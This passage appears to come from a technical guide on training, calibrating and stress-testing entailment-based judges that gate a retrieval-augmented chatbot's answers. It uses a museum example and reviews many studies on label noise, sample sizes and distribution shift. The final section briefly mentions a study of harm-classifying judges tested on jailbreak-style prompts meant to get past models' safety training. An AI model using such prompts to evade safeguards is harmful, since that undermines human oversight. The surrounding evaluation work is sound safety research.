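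Galimzianova and colleagues' classifier did better, with an F1 of 0.75 on 360 claims that were held back from training and included easier cases. It still labelled 29 of 89 unverifiable claims and 17 of 137 contradictions as entailment. A gate using those verdicts would have accepted 20% of the unsupported claims and 79% of the supported ones. Most of the wrongly accepted claims were unverifiable, so an operator adding training data should probably start with more unverifiable claims.

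### Training on the deployed generator's errors

Errors from the deployed generator match the documents, questions and style the gate will see, but collecting them is slow. The competition's experts needed about seven minutes per claim. At that speed, an operator would spend about 117 hours labelling 1,000 claims and, with a base error rate of 6.5%, would find about 65 errors.

The larger worry is that replacing the generator will leave the judge out of date. The evidence is mixed. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a separate model that reads the output. Leaving one of RAGTruth's six generators out of training lowered the classifier's score by only 0.003 on average, and scores for individual generators ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a similar classifier built on Mistral-Small-24B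 did almost as well after training on Llama's text as on Mistral's own. But InFi-Checker lost about ten points when a different model wrote the errors. This drop can't be a general weakness of training on requested errors, because Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluPeer* that detectors trained on one model's planted errors in peer reviews held up when other models planted them.

A judge may therefore lose little performance on a new generator's outputs if the documents, task and labelling rules stay the same. The large losses in Huang and Lane's tests came when these changed too. But RAGTruth dates from 2024, and we can't infer from its six generators how a judge would perform on a much stronger model that makes fewer and subtler errors. It is safer to include the deployed generator's errors without letting them dominate the training data, and to take the other errors from several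 other models and from errors produced on request.

### A written specification

The museum might write this specification before collecting any pairs.

| Item | Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Pages from every part of the website, in the lengths that the search step returns | The judge learns from short captions and then has to read whole documents |
| Generators | Answers from the current chatbot and at least three other models | The judge learns one model's phrasing and does worse after an upgrade |
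| Error types | At least 500 examples each of invented details, wrong numbers, swapped names, missing conditions and reversed causes | The judge misses a rare but costly error, such as offering everyone a members' discount |
| Error rate | A record of the share of unsupported claims, and a threshold set on data with the rate expected in use | The gate withholds far too much or too little |
| Close pairs | Every constructed claim appears once with a source that supports it and once with a nearly identical source that doesn't | The judge decides from the claim's wording or from shared words |
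| Neutral claims | A claim counts as unsupported unless it follows from the website, the user's message and common knowledge | The judge accepts plausible additions |
| Labellers | Two people label each claim independently, a third settles disputes, and the museum records agreement for each label | The judge learns from guesses |
| Baselines | On constructed pairs, a claim-only classifier and a word-overlap score must both come within five points of guessing | The dataset rewards shortcuts |
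| Held-out generator | One model's answers, and every source they draw on, stay out of training | The museum overestimates how the judge will do after an upgrade |

The minimum of 500 is a judgement. InFi-Check had about 1,566 examples per strategy, but that doesn't show that fewer would fail. More examples also won't help if labellers can't recognise the error, so a type they rarely agree on needs a clearer definition first. In the scientific competition, for example, only 95 claims had the label for missing information, and the first two experts hardly ever agreed on which claims deserved it.

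When the close pairs are exact, every claim appears once with each label, so a claim-only classifier will get exactly half of the examples right. This makes the claim-only baseline easy to interpret. The word-overlap baseline is harder to interpret on natural errors, because invented details tend to share fewer words with the source. For natural errors, the museum should leave the data unchanged and report the judge's accuracy separately on the examples that the word-overlap baseline misclassifies.

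Testing a judge on an unseen generator requires holding out the generator's source documents as well as its answers. In RAGTruth, all six generators answer from the same documents, so removing one generator's answers leaves its documents in training with the other five generators' answers. *Grounding Probes* removed those documents from training before measuring the effect of holding out a generator. Li and colleagues split their data by claim rather than by question, so every test question also appeared in training. They recommend keeping both questions and sources separate between training and test data.

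## Specifying the data a judge is tested and calibrated on

After training, an operator needs labelled outputs to calibrate the gate, which means setting its threshold, and to test how well the finished gate works. These outputs should be the deployed generator's own answers to real requests, and their labels should come from people or evidence independent of both the generator and the judge. Planted errors and other models' answers can be useful for training, but they are much less useful for calibration and testing because a risk figure applies only to the kind of output it was measured on.

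### Real requests and independent labels

Generators can have very different error rates on the same questions. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, on RAGTruth's questions, 4.4% of GPT-4's responses contained unsupported or contradicted text, compared with 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. A gate with the first example's false-accept and true-accept rates (25% and 90%) would have a selective risk of 1.3% on GPT-4's responses and 23% on Llama-2-7B's.

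The requests in the calibration data matter too. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets thresholds for LLM judges that pick the better of two answers, with the aim that at most 10% of accepted picks are wrong. Thresholds calibrated on RewardBench, an easy benchmark, led to error rates of 15 to 20% on two harder benchmarks.

Independent labels are harder to get, and some studies don't use them. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a filter that deletes low-scoring claims from an answer. The same model wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled the claims. With GPT-4o-mini, a 95% target and questions from real web searches, 96.4% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported, including the empty answers, which made up about 90% of the total. Of the answers with any text left, 71.7% were fully supported.

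Even the 71.7% depends on GPT-4o-mini's labels for its own claims. The model had a reference answer when it labelled them, which should have caught some mistakes, but it may still have accepted some of its own errors. Rehman and Yeh acknowledge that systematic labelling errors would weaken the target.

### A 10% limit that let through 20%

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a risk figure depends on the labels. They studied systems that turn a question into an SQL database query. These systems have the same kind of gate as entailment judges, based on a confidence score.

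Each system wrote 50 queries for each of 508 questions. The researchers ran the queries and grouped those that returned the same result. The system's answer came from the largest group, and that group's share of the queries was the confidence score. The researchers used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold that should limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions, and checked it on the other half. The share of all questions answered wrongly is lower than selective risk, because it also counts the questions on which the system abstained. The difference is small for the two systems discussed below, which answered more than 90% of questions.

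They compared two automatic rules for labelling an answer:

- The single-database rule runs the generated query and the benchmark's reference query on the one database supplied with the benchmark. The answer is correct if the results match.
- The test-suite rule runs both queries on a few dozen databases with the same structure. The answer is correct only if the results match on all of them.

The second rule, the test-suite rule, is meant to reject queries that match the reference query's result only by coincidence. One question is how much the youngest dog weighs. A query for the youngest pet of any kind gives the same result if that pet is a dog, but not on a database where it is a cat. The benchmark's reference query for this question makes that mistake, so the test-suite rule rejects a correct query, and both rules accept one that repeats the mistake. Liu and colleagues estimate that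 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query.

Two SQL experts then judged 1,028 distinct answers from two of the systems. They saw the question, the database structure and the generated query, but not the reference query, the confidence score or either automatic label. They had to run each query. They agreed on whether the answer was correct for 97.9% of the items. The table shows the risk of the same gate, calibrated with single-database labels, as measured with each source of labels.

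| System | Single database | Test suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

An operator using the single-database labels would have believed that both gates met the 10% limit. A strict labelling rule isn't necessarily cautious, as the stricter rule gave a figure that was too low for one system and too high for the other. According to the experts, 15 to 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong, while more than 60% of those it rejected were not.

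Checking only the rejected answers made the estimate worse. Before the experts' review, an AI reviewer had re-examined every answer that the test suite rejected and decided that most were not real errors. With those corrections, Kwai-32B's risk appeared to be 4.8%, about half of what the gate had reported, because nobody had checked the accepted answers for mistakes. An operator who reviews only the answers that users complain about losing can underestimate risk in the same way. *Verify with Caution* (2025) suggests finding possibly wrong human labels by looking for disagreements with a strong judge. That will find some bad labels, but not the ones where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake.

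### Scores that helped to make their own labels

The choice of labels also affected which confidence score looked best. Liu and colleagues built two versions of each of four scores, one grouping the queries by their results on the single database and the other by their results on the test suite. They compared the scores by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. In all 16 combinations of score and system, a score did better under the labelling rule used to group its queries.

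Evaluating with the test suite's labels overstated the advantage of the score built with that suite. Under those labels, the score beat the other version by 9.2 points on Kwai-32B and 8.3 on XiYan-32B. Under the experts' labels, it led by 7.0 points on Kwai-32B and by only 1.5 on XiYan-32B, a lead that could be chance.

A gate based on entailment can have the same problem when one classifier is used for both the confidence score and the correctness labels. Suppose a museum's chatbot answers a question several times, and the classifier groups the answers that entail one another. If it overlooks conditions, it may group "Children under 12 get in free" with "Children get in free", which raises the confidence score. It may also mark both as correct when it compares them with a reference answer. The score will then seem to predict correctness well, partly because the same mistake affects the score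 and the label.

The figures of 20.0% and 17.2% don't apply to other kinds of output, because they come from one benchmark and two closely related systems, and database queries fail in their own ways. Other kinds of output also need someone to label both accepted and rejected examples without seeing the judge's score, since that requirement doesn't depend on SQL.

### Random and one-sided label errors

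Some label errors make a gate too cautious. Badshah and colleagues randomly flipped some of their calibration labels but not the test labels. Salem, Pontes and colleagues did the same with models that answer multiple-choice science questions (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026). Both studies set a 10% limit on selective risk. The table shows results for one judge from the first study, on RewardBench, and one model from the second.

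| Labels flipped | Llama-3.1-70B judge: risk | Llama-3.1-70B judge: coverage | Qwen3-4B: risk | Qwen3-4B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 93.3% | 7.0% | 84.9% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 64.6% | 2.8% | 56.6% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 0.2% | 8.5% |

Most released outputs are correct, so random flips create many more false errors than they hide. If 5% of the released outputs are really wrong and 10% of the labels flip, the apparent error rate is

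0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

and calibration raises the threshold in response. Even if every released output were correct, 10% of them would appear to be wrong. That is why so little gets through a 10% limit at that level of noise. For the same reason, an operator can't expect to meet a 5% limit using labels that are wrong at random 5% of the time.

Labels that miss errors have the opposite effect. If *m* is the share of errors among released outputs that the labels miss, and the labels never mark a correct output as wrong, then

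true selective risk = reported selective risk / (1 − *m*)

When the reported risk is 5%, the true risk is 6.7% if the labels miss a quarter of the errors, and 12.5% if they miss 60%. Calibrating on such labels also produces a lower threshold, so coverage rises and the gate seems to perform well.

Human labels can be one-sided in this way. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a revised set. The two sets differed on 1,546 responses, 676 of which had no unsupported text marked in the original labels. One overlooked claim was that a fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm", when the source said only that it would have to establish damages. The revised labels may also contain mistakes, but a labeller could easily miss an error like that one.

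Labels from models don't always err in the same direction. For *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B labelled responses from three other models, two of them smaller Qwen models. In the sample that the researchers checked, its errors were mostly flags on supported text, and clear misses were rare, although the shared model family might be expected to make it miss unsupported text.

An operator who uses automatic labels should therefore have people check some of them and correct for the errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by estimating two rates on a calibration set: the share of wrong outputs that the automatic labeller flags (*f*<sub>1</sub>) and the share of correct outputs that it flags (*f*<sub>0</sub>). The relation between the apparent and true error rates gives

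true rate = (apparent rate − *f*<sub>0</sub>) / (*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>)

If the labeller flags 75% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones, an apparent error rate of 5% means a true error rate of 4.1%. If it flags only 40% of the wrong ones, the true rate is 7.9%. For selective risk, the operator has to measure both of the labeller's flagging rates on released outputs. The judge has missed the errors in those outputs, and a labeller that resembles the judge will probably miss more of them than of errors in general.

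### How many outputs to label

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, an operator who finds no failures needs an *n* large enough to bring that chance down to 5%. When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Each failure found raises the number of outputs needed.

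| Failures found | Released outputs needed to show selective risk below 5% | Wrong outputs needed to show a false-accept rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The last column counts only wrong outputs, which the operator has to find by labelling. If 5% of the generator's outputs are wrong, finding about 300 wrong ones means labelling about 6,000 outputs. At seven minutes each, as in the scientific-claims competition, that would take 700 hours, whereas labelling 59 released outputs would take about seven hours.

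Selective risk and the false-accept rate require different samples. Selective risk is the error rate among released outputs, so a random sample of those outputs is enough to measure it. But if only 2% of a generator's answers are wrong, a judge that accepts everything will have a selective risk of 2%, and the operator won't learn from this sample that the judge is useless until the generator gets worse. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Measuring it requires wrong outputs, including those the gate withheld, so the system must record withheld outputs and their scores. A random sample taken before gating can be used to measure both, but most of it will be correct outputs, which provide no information about false accepts.

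The test should also use more than the minimum of 59 outputs, because a gate with a true selective risk of 2% has only a 30% chance of making no errors on 59. With 300 outputs and up to eight errors allowed, the same gate would pass about 85% of the time, and passing would still show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. The operator has to fix the number of outputs beforehand, because adding more after each failure until the gate passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

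Small samples may be unable to support any conclusion. Salem and colleagues found that 25 labelled examples could never certify a 10% limit, even with no errors among them. Certifying that limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 examples.

Operators can reduce labelling work by starting with suspicious outputs, provided that they also sample the rest and weight the results. Liu and colleagues used this method to estimate the share of faulty reference queries. Experts checked all 73 questions that an AI reviewer had flagged and found 40 faulty queries. They also checked 40 of the 130 questions that the reviewer had examined but not flagged, and 40 of the 305 that it had never examined. In these two samples, 20% and 7.5% of the queries were faulty, which implies about 26 and 23 faulty queries in the full groups and an estimated total of 89 out of 508, or 17.5%. Most of the uncertainty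 came from the unexamined group, where each faulty query found represents nearly eight. An operator who labelled only the suspicious outputs would miss the errors that look fine, which are the most likely to get through a gate.

A calibration set can be fairly small. In Badshah and colleagues' tests with a 10% risk limit, 50 examples were enough to keep average risk within the limit, and larger sets mainly increased coverage. For Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena, coverage was 43% with 50 examples, 56% with 200 and 58% with 1,000. But their judges were wrong in roughly 10 to 25% of cases. If errors are rarer and the limit is tighter, a set of 200 may contain too few errors to set the threshold accurately.

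### When labellers disagree

For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators judged each sentence of an answer against long documents. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers assigned two annotators to each sentence and added more, up to six, when they disagreed. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but sentences on which the first two annotators agree and are both wrong are never rechecked. An 11% error rate in the labels is also too high for measuring a selective risk of 5%. Operators with long or technical sources may need expert annotators, or may need to show annotators shorter extracts that include all the relevant evidence.

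Some disagreements are about the rule rather than the facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous examples from a collection of fact-checking datasets, which changed the ranking of ten judges. The judges scored much lower on the ambiguous examples, possibly because each dataset has its own convention for labeling them. A decision specification settles many of these cases in advance. For the rest, the operator can report selective risk twice, counting the unresolved outputs first as correct and then as wrong. If 300 released answers include six errors and nine unresolved cases, the risk is between 2% and 5%.

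People checking automatic labels shouldn't see those labels first. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) used a language model to grade answers about videos, then had two outside annotators check 293 of the answers without seeing the grades. The annotators agreed with the model on 97.6% of them. This agreement is good, but the remaining 2.4% is about half of a 5% risk limit, so a gate's operator would also want to know how many of the disagreements were errors the model had missed.

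### Groups of requests, separate sets and expiry

A gate can perform well on average and still fail on one group of requests. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, with a 10% limit. When hard questions made up half of the test set, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced this to zero, partly because the model answered fewer questions.

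The operator should choose the groups, often called slices, before anyone sees the labels. Each slice needs its own sample, and testing several at once raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. To account for this, Salem and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among the slices. With four slices, the 5% becomes 1.25% each, and the minimum rises from 59 to 86 error-free released outputs per slice.

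The outputs used to calibrate a judge must be different from those used to test it. A threshold chosen because it just meets an error limit on one set will often fail to meet it on another. In Badshah and colleagues' comparison, thresholds chosen this way for a 10% limit had error rates of 11.6% and 12.4% with two of the four judges on one benchmark. Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. If an operator tries five judges on the same set and keeps the best, that judge's score will probably overstate how well it performs.

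A good test result goes out of date. When Salem and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking Qwen3-4B to reason before it answered, its selective risk at the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought the risk down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the prompt in formal language hardly mattered. Since an operator can't easily tell beforehand which changes are harmless, any change to the generator, the judge, the prompt or the search step should trigger a new test. A fixed expiry date for test results is still useful because visitors may start asking about different things without anyone at the museum noticing.

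### The museum's test specification

The museum might write the following for a chatbot that is wrong about 5% of the time. The three-month limit is a judgement, and a museum whose exhibitions change every few weeks would want a shorter one.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Population | The current chatbot's answers to real visitors in the past month, with the pages it retrieved, including answers that the gate withheld |
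| Sampling | 600 answers drawn at random before gating, which should include about 30 wrong ones. If the judge accepts none of them, that is just enough to show a false-accept rate below 10%. The released answers in the sample measure selective risk |
| Label rule | Labellers check each claim against the decision specification, and one unsupported claim makes the answer wrong. They don't see the judge's score or the gate's decision |
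| Disagreement | The same procedure as for the training data, except that the museum reports unresolved answers both as correct and as wrong |
| Slices | Ticket prices, opening hours, accessibility and requests in languages other than English, with at least 86 released answers each. Extra answers drawn to reach 86 count only towards their own slice |
| Separation | 500 other answers for calibration, with repeated questions kept in the same set. The museum uses the test set once, after it has chosen the judge and the threshold |
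| Expiry | Three months, or immediately after a change to the generator, judge, prompt or search step, or a major rewrite of the website |

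## Measuring how much a judge loses under distribution shift

The museum's test covers only its current visitors, pages and chatbot, so it doesn't show how the gate will behave when one of those changes. An operator can find out in advance by deliberately changing the judge's inputs and measuring the false-accept and true-accept rates after each change.

### One change at a time

1. Choose the judge, its prompt and its threshold on familiar data, then freeze all three.
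2. Run the frozen gate on a fresh familiar sample to get baseline rates.
3. Build a slice of test data that differs from the familiar sample in a single respect.
4. Run the gate on the slice. Report the false-accept and true-accept rates, each with an interval.
5. Return to the familiar sample before making the next change.

The threshold stays fixed because resetting it can hide the loss. Resetting it on every slice shows how well the judge could do with labels from the new text, but an operator won't have those labels when the text first arrives.

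Changing only one thing is harder than it sounds, because other things tend to change with it.

| Change | How to isolate it | What tends to change as well |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Ask the same generator about a new subject, with the same prompt and labelling rule | The base error rate |
| Generator | Give another model the same questions and documents | Answer length and the mix of errors |
| Length | Add irrelevant passages to the source and keep the answer | Where in the source the evidence sits |
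| Error type | Plant different errors in the same correct answers | How much of the source's wording the answer keeps |

*Verify with Caution* tested the effect of document length on Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can read a long document whole, by giving it the same documents in 500-token pieces. On WiCE, with nothing else changed, this raised the share of supported claims it rejected from 15.7% to 35.7% and lowered the share of unsupported claims it accepted from 13.7% to 9.8%. Most of the loss would show up as lower coverage.

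*JuryProbe* (2026) shows why error types need separate slices. Given a reference text, its LLM judges accepted all 300 clean claims and 42 of 300 claims with an appended contradictory statement. The reference didn't mention the added statements, so checking for consistency with it missed some of them. An earlier version of the paper reported a false-accept rate of zero for this condition, but that figure came from a simulation that filled in the correct verdicts without running the judges.

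Each rate needs an interval that works for small samples. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson's interval to compare a model's accuracy across groups at a fixed threshold. If a judge accepts *k* of *n* wrong outputs, the 95% interval is

[*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)] / (*n* + 3.84)

Suppose the museum's gate accepts 12 of 60 wrong answers about tickets and 24 of 60 about a new exhibition. The intervals for the two rates are 12% to 32% and 29% to 53%. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 1.7% of the time. Because the museum is testing four slices, the limit for each is 1.25%, so it can't yet conclude that the gate is worse on the exhibition. The result doesn't show that the gate works equally well on both either, so the museum needs more labelled answers.

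Error rates measured on very small subsets are too imprecise to settle much. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. A second judge disputed 11 of them, and 3 of those 11 were wrong, or 27% (interval 9.7% to 56.6%).

An LLM judge may also give different verdicts on the same input. In *SIFT* (2026), which tests detectors of unfaithful reasoning, random sampling caused more than 80% of the instability and distribution shift caused the rest. An operator should therefore run the baseline at least twice and measure how much the results differ before attributing a drop in performance to the new text.

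### What a single score can hide

*Grounding Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.663 for MiniCheck on RAGTruth's three tasks combined. Within each task, MiniCheck scored between 0.490 and 0.605. Random guessing would score 0.5.

A judge's pooled AUROC can be higher than its AUROC on any single task because the tasks have different error rates, from 17.8% to 64.3%. For example, a judge could ignore the answers' content and give a low score to every answer in the task with the most errors and a high score to every answer in the task with the fewest. With equal numbers of answers from those two tasks, its pooled AUROC would be 0.74, even though its AUROC within each task would be 0.5. A gate built on that judge would block every answer from the task with the most errors, including the correct ones.

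AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold. Unfamiliar text can lower the scores of both correct and wrong outputs without changing their order. AUROC then stays the same, but a frozen threshold rejects far more outputs. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found a similar problem in a different task. A detector with a strong AUROC labelled most human-written text from unfamiliar domains as machine-written once it had a usable threshold.

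F1 has a different weakness, because it depends on the base error rate. In *HalluScan* (2026), thresholds set in domains with many errors gave F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar domains and 0.06 on commonsense questions, where only 2.5% of answers were wrong. Flagging every answer would score about 0.05 on the commonsense questions and 0.96 on the scientific questions, where 93% of answers were wrong. So the drop in F1 may be very weak evidence about the detectors. The false-accept rate is computed only on wrong outputs and the true-accept rate only on correct ones, so both avoid this problem.

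A judge that passes overall can still fail on a subset. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), an LLM judge passed an aggregate test of choosing between answers, but on the subset about following precise instructions, it clearly sided with the dataset's preferred answer in only 58 of 154 calls. In most of the other calls, it was neutral.

### Five fact-checkers beneath their averages

*Verify with Caution* tested five fact-checkers in the same way: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models. It used the validation claims of LLM-AggreFact and split RAGTruth into its four parts, which made 14 datasets. The two best fact-checkers, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had average balanced accuracies of 76.9% and 76.7%. The table gives both rates for five of the datasets, in percent.

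| Dataset | GPT-4-turbo: unsupported accepted | GPT-4-turbo: supported accepted | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: unsupported accepted | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: supported accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 71.2 | 97.8 | 69.5 | 94.0 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 59.3 | 96.3 | 47.5 | 91.6 |
| ExpertQA | 46.9 | 68.5 | 33.2 | 53.2 |
| WiCE | 25.6 | 85.2 | 13.7 | 84.3 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 14.5 | 74.4 | 9.3 | 64.7 |
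| Average of all 14 | 34.1 | 87.9 | 30.6 | 84.0 |

GPT-4-turbo's false-accept rate varied almost fivefold across datasets. If 20% of claims were wrong in every dataset, a gate using its verdicts would have a selective risk (the share of accepted claims that are wrong) of 4.6% on text like FactCheck-GPT's and 15.4% on text like AggreFact-CNN's. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo accepted more unsupported claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B withheld more supported ones.

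The two models also flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either model flagged were flagged by both. An operator who studied one judge's rejections to learn what the generator gets wrong would have reached different conclusions with the other judge.

Estimates of a generator's error rate were sometimes far off. For one generator in TofuEval-MediaSum, people found errors in 49.0% of summaries. GPT-4-turbo's verdicts implied 19.2% and those of MiniCheck's RoBERTa version implied 78.8%, even though both judges had a balanced accuracy of just under 69% on that dataset. Correcting such estimates with a judge's known error rates can make them worse if those rates were measured on a different generator. When the researchers measured the correction on GPT-3.5-turbo, the generator with the fewest errors, and applied it to the other generators' news summaries,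 the average error in the estimates grew from 4.5 to 65.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo's output contained too few errors to measure how often the judge caught them.

Across many of the datasets, the fact-checkers' errors varied with how closely a claim's wording matched the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording was far from the source's. Results should therefore be reported separately for different levels of overlap with the source, which an operator can compute without labels.

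All five fact-checkers are at least two years old, and current ones may balance false accepts and false rejects more evenly, but the trade-off is still uneven in some recent results. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared several LLM judges with people on 300 outputs. The judge with the lowest overall agreement, gpt-oss-20b at 91.0%, wrongly accepted only one output. The others agreed with people up to 94.3% of the time but wrongly accepted between 8 and 21 outputs. gpt-oss-20b would be the better choice for most gates.

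When human labels are missing, comparing two judges' results can help decide which parts of the data to label first. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI answers and an LLM judge flagged 11.0%. It is unclear which figure is closer to the true rate, but both judges flagged finance more often than any other subject.

### "The Semantic Illusion" and its swapped answers

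Sinha's study gives the most striking evidence that error type matters. Its detector averages three scores. The first is the answer's distance from the nearest source document in an embedding space, where texts about similar things are close together. The second is 1 minus the entailment score of the worst-supported sentence. The third is the share of the answer's content words that have no close match in the source. For each test set, Sinha chose the threshold that should catch 95% of that set's wrong answers, then counted how many faithful answers the detector rejected.

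| Test set | Where the errors came from | Wrong answers accepted | Faithful answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 4.2% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 5.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models doing ordinary tasks | 5.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 writing biographies | 3.5% | 50% |

On HaluEval, the entailment score alone also rejected every faithful answer. At a looser threshold, the detector caught 81% of the errors but still rejected 90% of the faithful answers, which is worse than flagging answers at random. A pair of entailment classifiers modelled on Goswami and Kurra's system rejected 57% of the faithful answers, and GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, rejected 7%. Sinha concludes that measures of similarity and entailment can't detect plausible errors and that reasoning can.

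GPT-4o-mini's 7% rejection rate for faithful answers overstates its advantage, because it caught only 67% of the errors. Sinha estimates that the averaged detector, set to catch the same 67%, would reject about 78% of faithful answers. GPT-4o-mini therefore clearly beats that detector, but it doesn't clearly beat the pair of classifiers. With a base error rate of 20%, a gate using GPT-4o-mini would release 81% of answers, and 8.1% of those would be wrong. A gate using the classifiers would release 36%, and 3.8% of those would be wrong. An operator who wants at most 5% of released answers to be wrong would have to choose the classifiers, even though they release far fewer.

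Several other parts of the study are weak:

- Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real, although ChatGPT wrote them on request. Only RAGTruth and WikiBio contain errors that models made in ordinary use.
- The RAGTruth figure rests on 65 faithful answers, with an interval from 77% to 95%. For WikiBio, 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors, which leaves at most 19 faithful ones. Half of 19 is compatible with anything from 29% to 71%.
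- Sinha says that errors score higher than faithful answers on WikiBio but lower on HaluEval, and uses this reversal to argue that better models make errors that are harder to detect. The study's own averages show no reversal. On HaluEval, errors averaged 0.332 and faithful answers 0.302, so errors scored higher there too, just by less.

The study also used a different threshold for each dataset, 0.474 for the swapped answers and 0.060 for HaluEval. If HaluEval's scores are roughly bell-shaped, keeping the first threshold would have let through about five in six of the wrong answers and rejected fewer than one in ten of the faithful ones. A gate that kept its threshold when moved from the swapped answers to HaluEval would therefore have failed by letting wrong answers through, which is the opposite of the failure in the table.

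The warning about easy test errors still holds. A detector that separated swapped answers perfectly was nearly useless on RAGTruth's ordinary errors, even at the favourable end of the interval. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) supports this with a much larger comparison of 22 detection methods. A plain text-similarity score did almost perfectly on widely used test sets because of how those sets were built, and most established methods fell to near chance under controlled conditions.

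Sinha's results don't support the stronger conclusion that entailment can't work for this task. The averaged detector used a general classifier trained on MultiNLI, and replacing it with two classifiers cut false rejections by nearly half. Sinha didn't test any classifier trained to check claims against documents.

Requested errors can still help an operator choose a judge for text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), the accuracy of 14 models on requested errors in English text had a correlation of 0.95 with their accuracy on natural ones, so the better judges on one set tended to be the better judges on the other. For records of what AI agents did, the correlation was only 0.17. Even a high correlation doesn't show that a judge's false-accept rate will be the same on both sets. Lin and colleagues tested their peer-review detectors on 1,161 real reviews. The best detector, trained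 only on planted errors, caught all 20 genuine ones but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. With so few genuine errors, its true catch rate could be as low as 84%.

### Making an answer worse in steps

*Can We Trust the Judges?* tests whether a judge's score falls steadily as an answer gets worse. A language model paraphrased correct answers to 100 questions people had typed into Google, then added errors in four stages. In an answer about American Independence Day, the first stage changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, and by the fourth stage the colonies have won independence from Spain instead of Britain.

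The researchers measured the agreement between score and stage with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if a score ranks every version correctly from best to worst. Tau was between −0.70 and −0.86 for six LLM judges, and between −0.94 and −0.96 for methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one. Llama 3.3 70B allows a comparison of the two approaches with the same language model. Its tau was −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answers and an entailment classifier gave the verdicts.

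The researchers acknowledge that a score that only counted words shared with the reference would also fall in this test, because each stage changes more words. Ruling out word overlap as the explanation requires edits that change the wording but keep the facts. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) uses seven kinds of edit intended to do that, including paraphrase and simplification, though it relies on an entailment model to check that the facts stayed the same. The museum could run a small version by having someone reword 100 correct answers, then counting how many the gate newly rejects.

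The results are also less relevant to a gate than they look. If one false claim makes an answer unacceptable, the score should drop to the bottom at the first stage and stay there, but a judge that strict would do badly on this test. The score from one of the best methods, part of the RAGAS toolkit, fell gradually from 1 to about 0.2 as the errors accumulated, as an average over claims does. A gate mainly needs to separate the correct paraphrase from the version with the first few errors, and a correlation over all five versions doesn't show how well a judge does that. The experiments first appeared in 2025 and use models from that time.

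### Harm judges and combined changes

Changing one thing at a time assumes that the changes have roughly separate effects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a case where they don't. It studied four judges that decide whether a chatbot's output is harmful, using outputs from four open-weight models. Many of the prompts were meant to get past the models' safety training. The researchers varied the prompt style, the model and the subject, and compared the judges' decisions with human labels.

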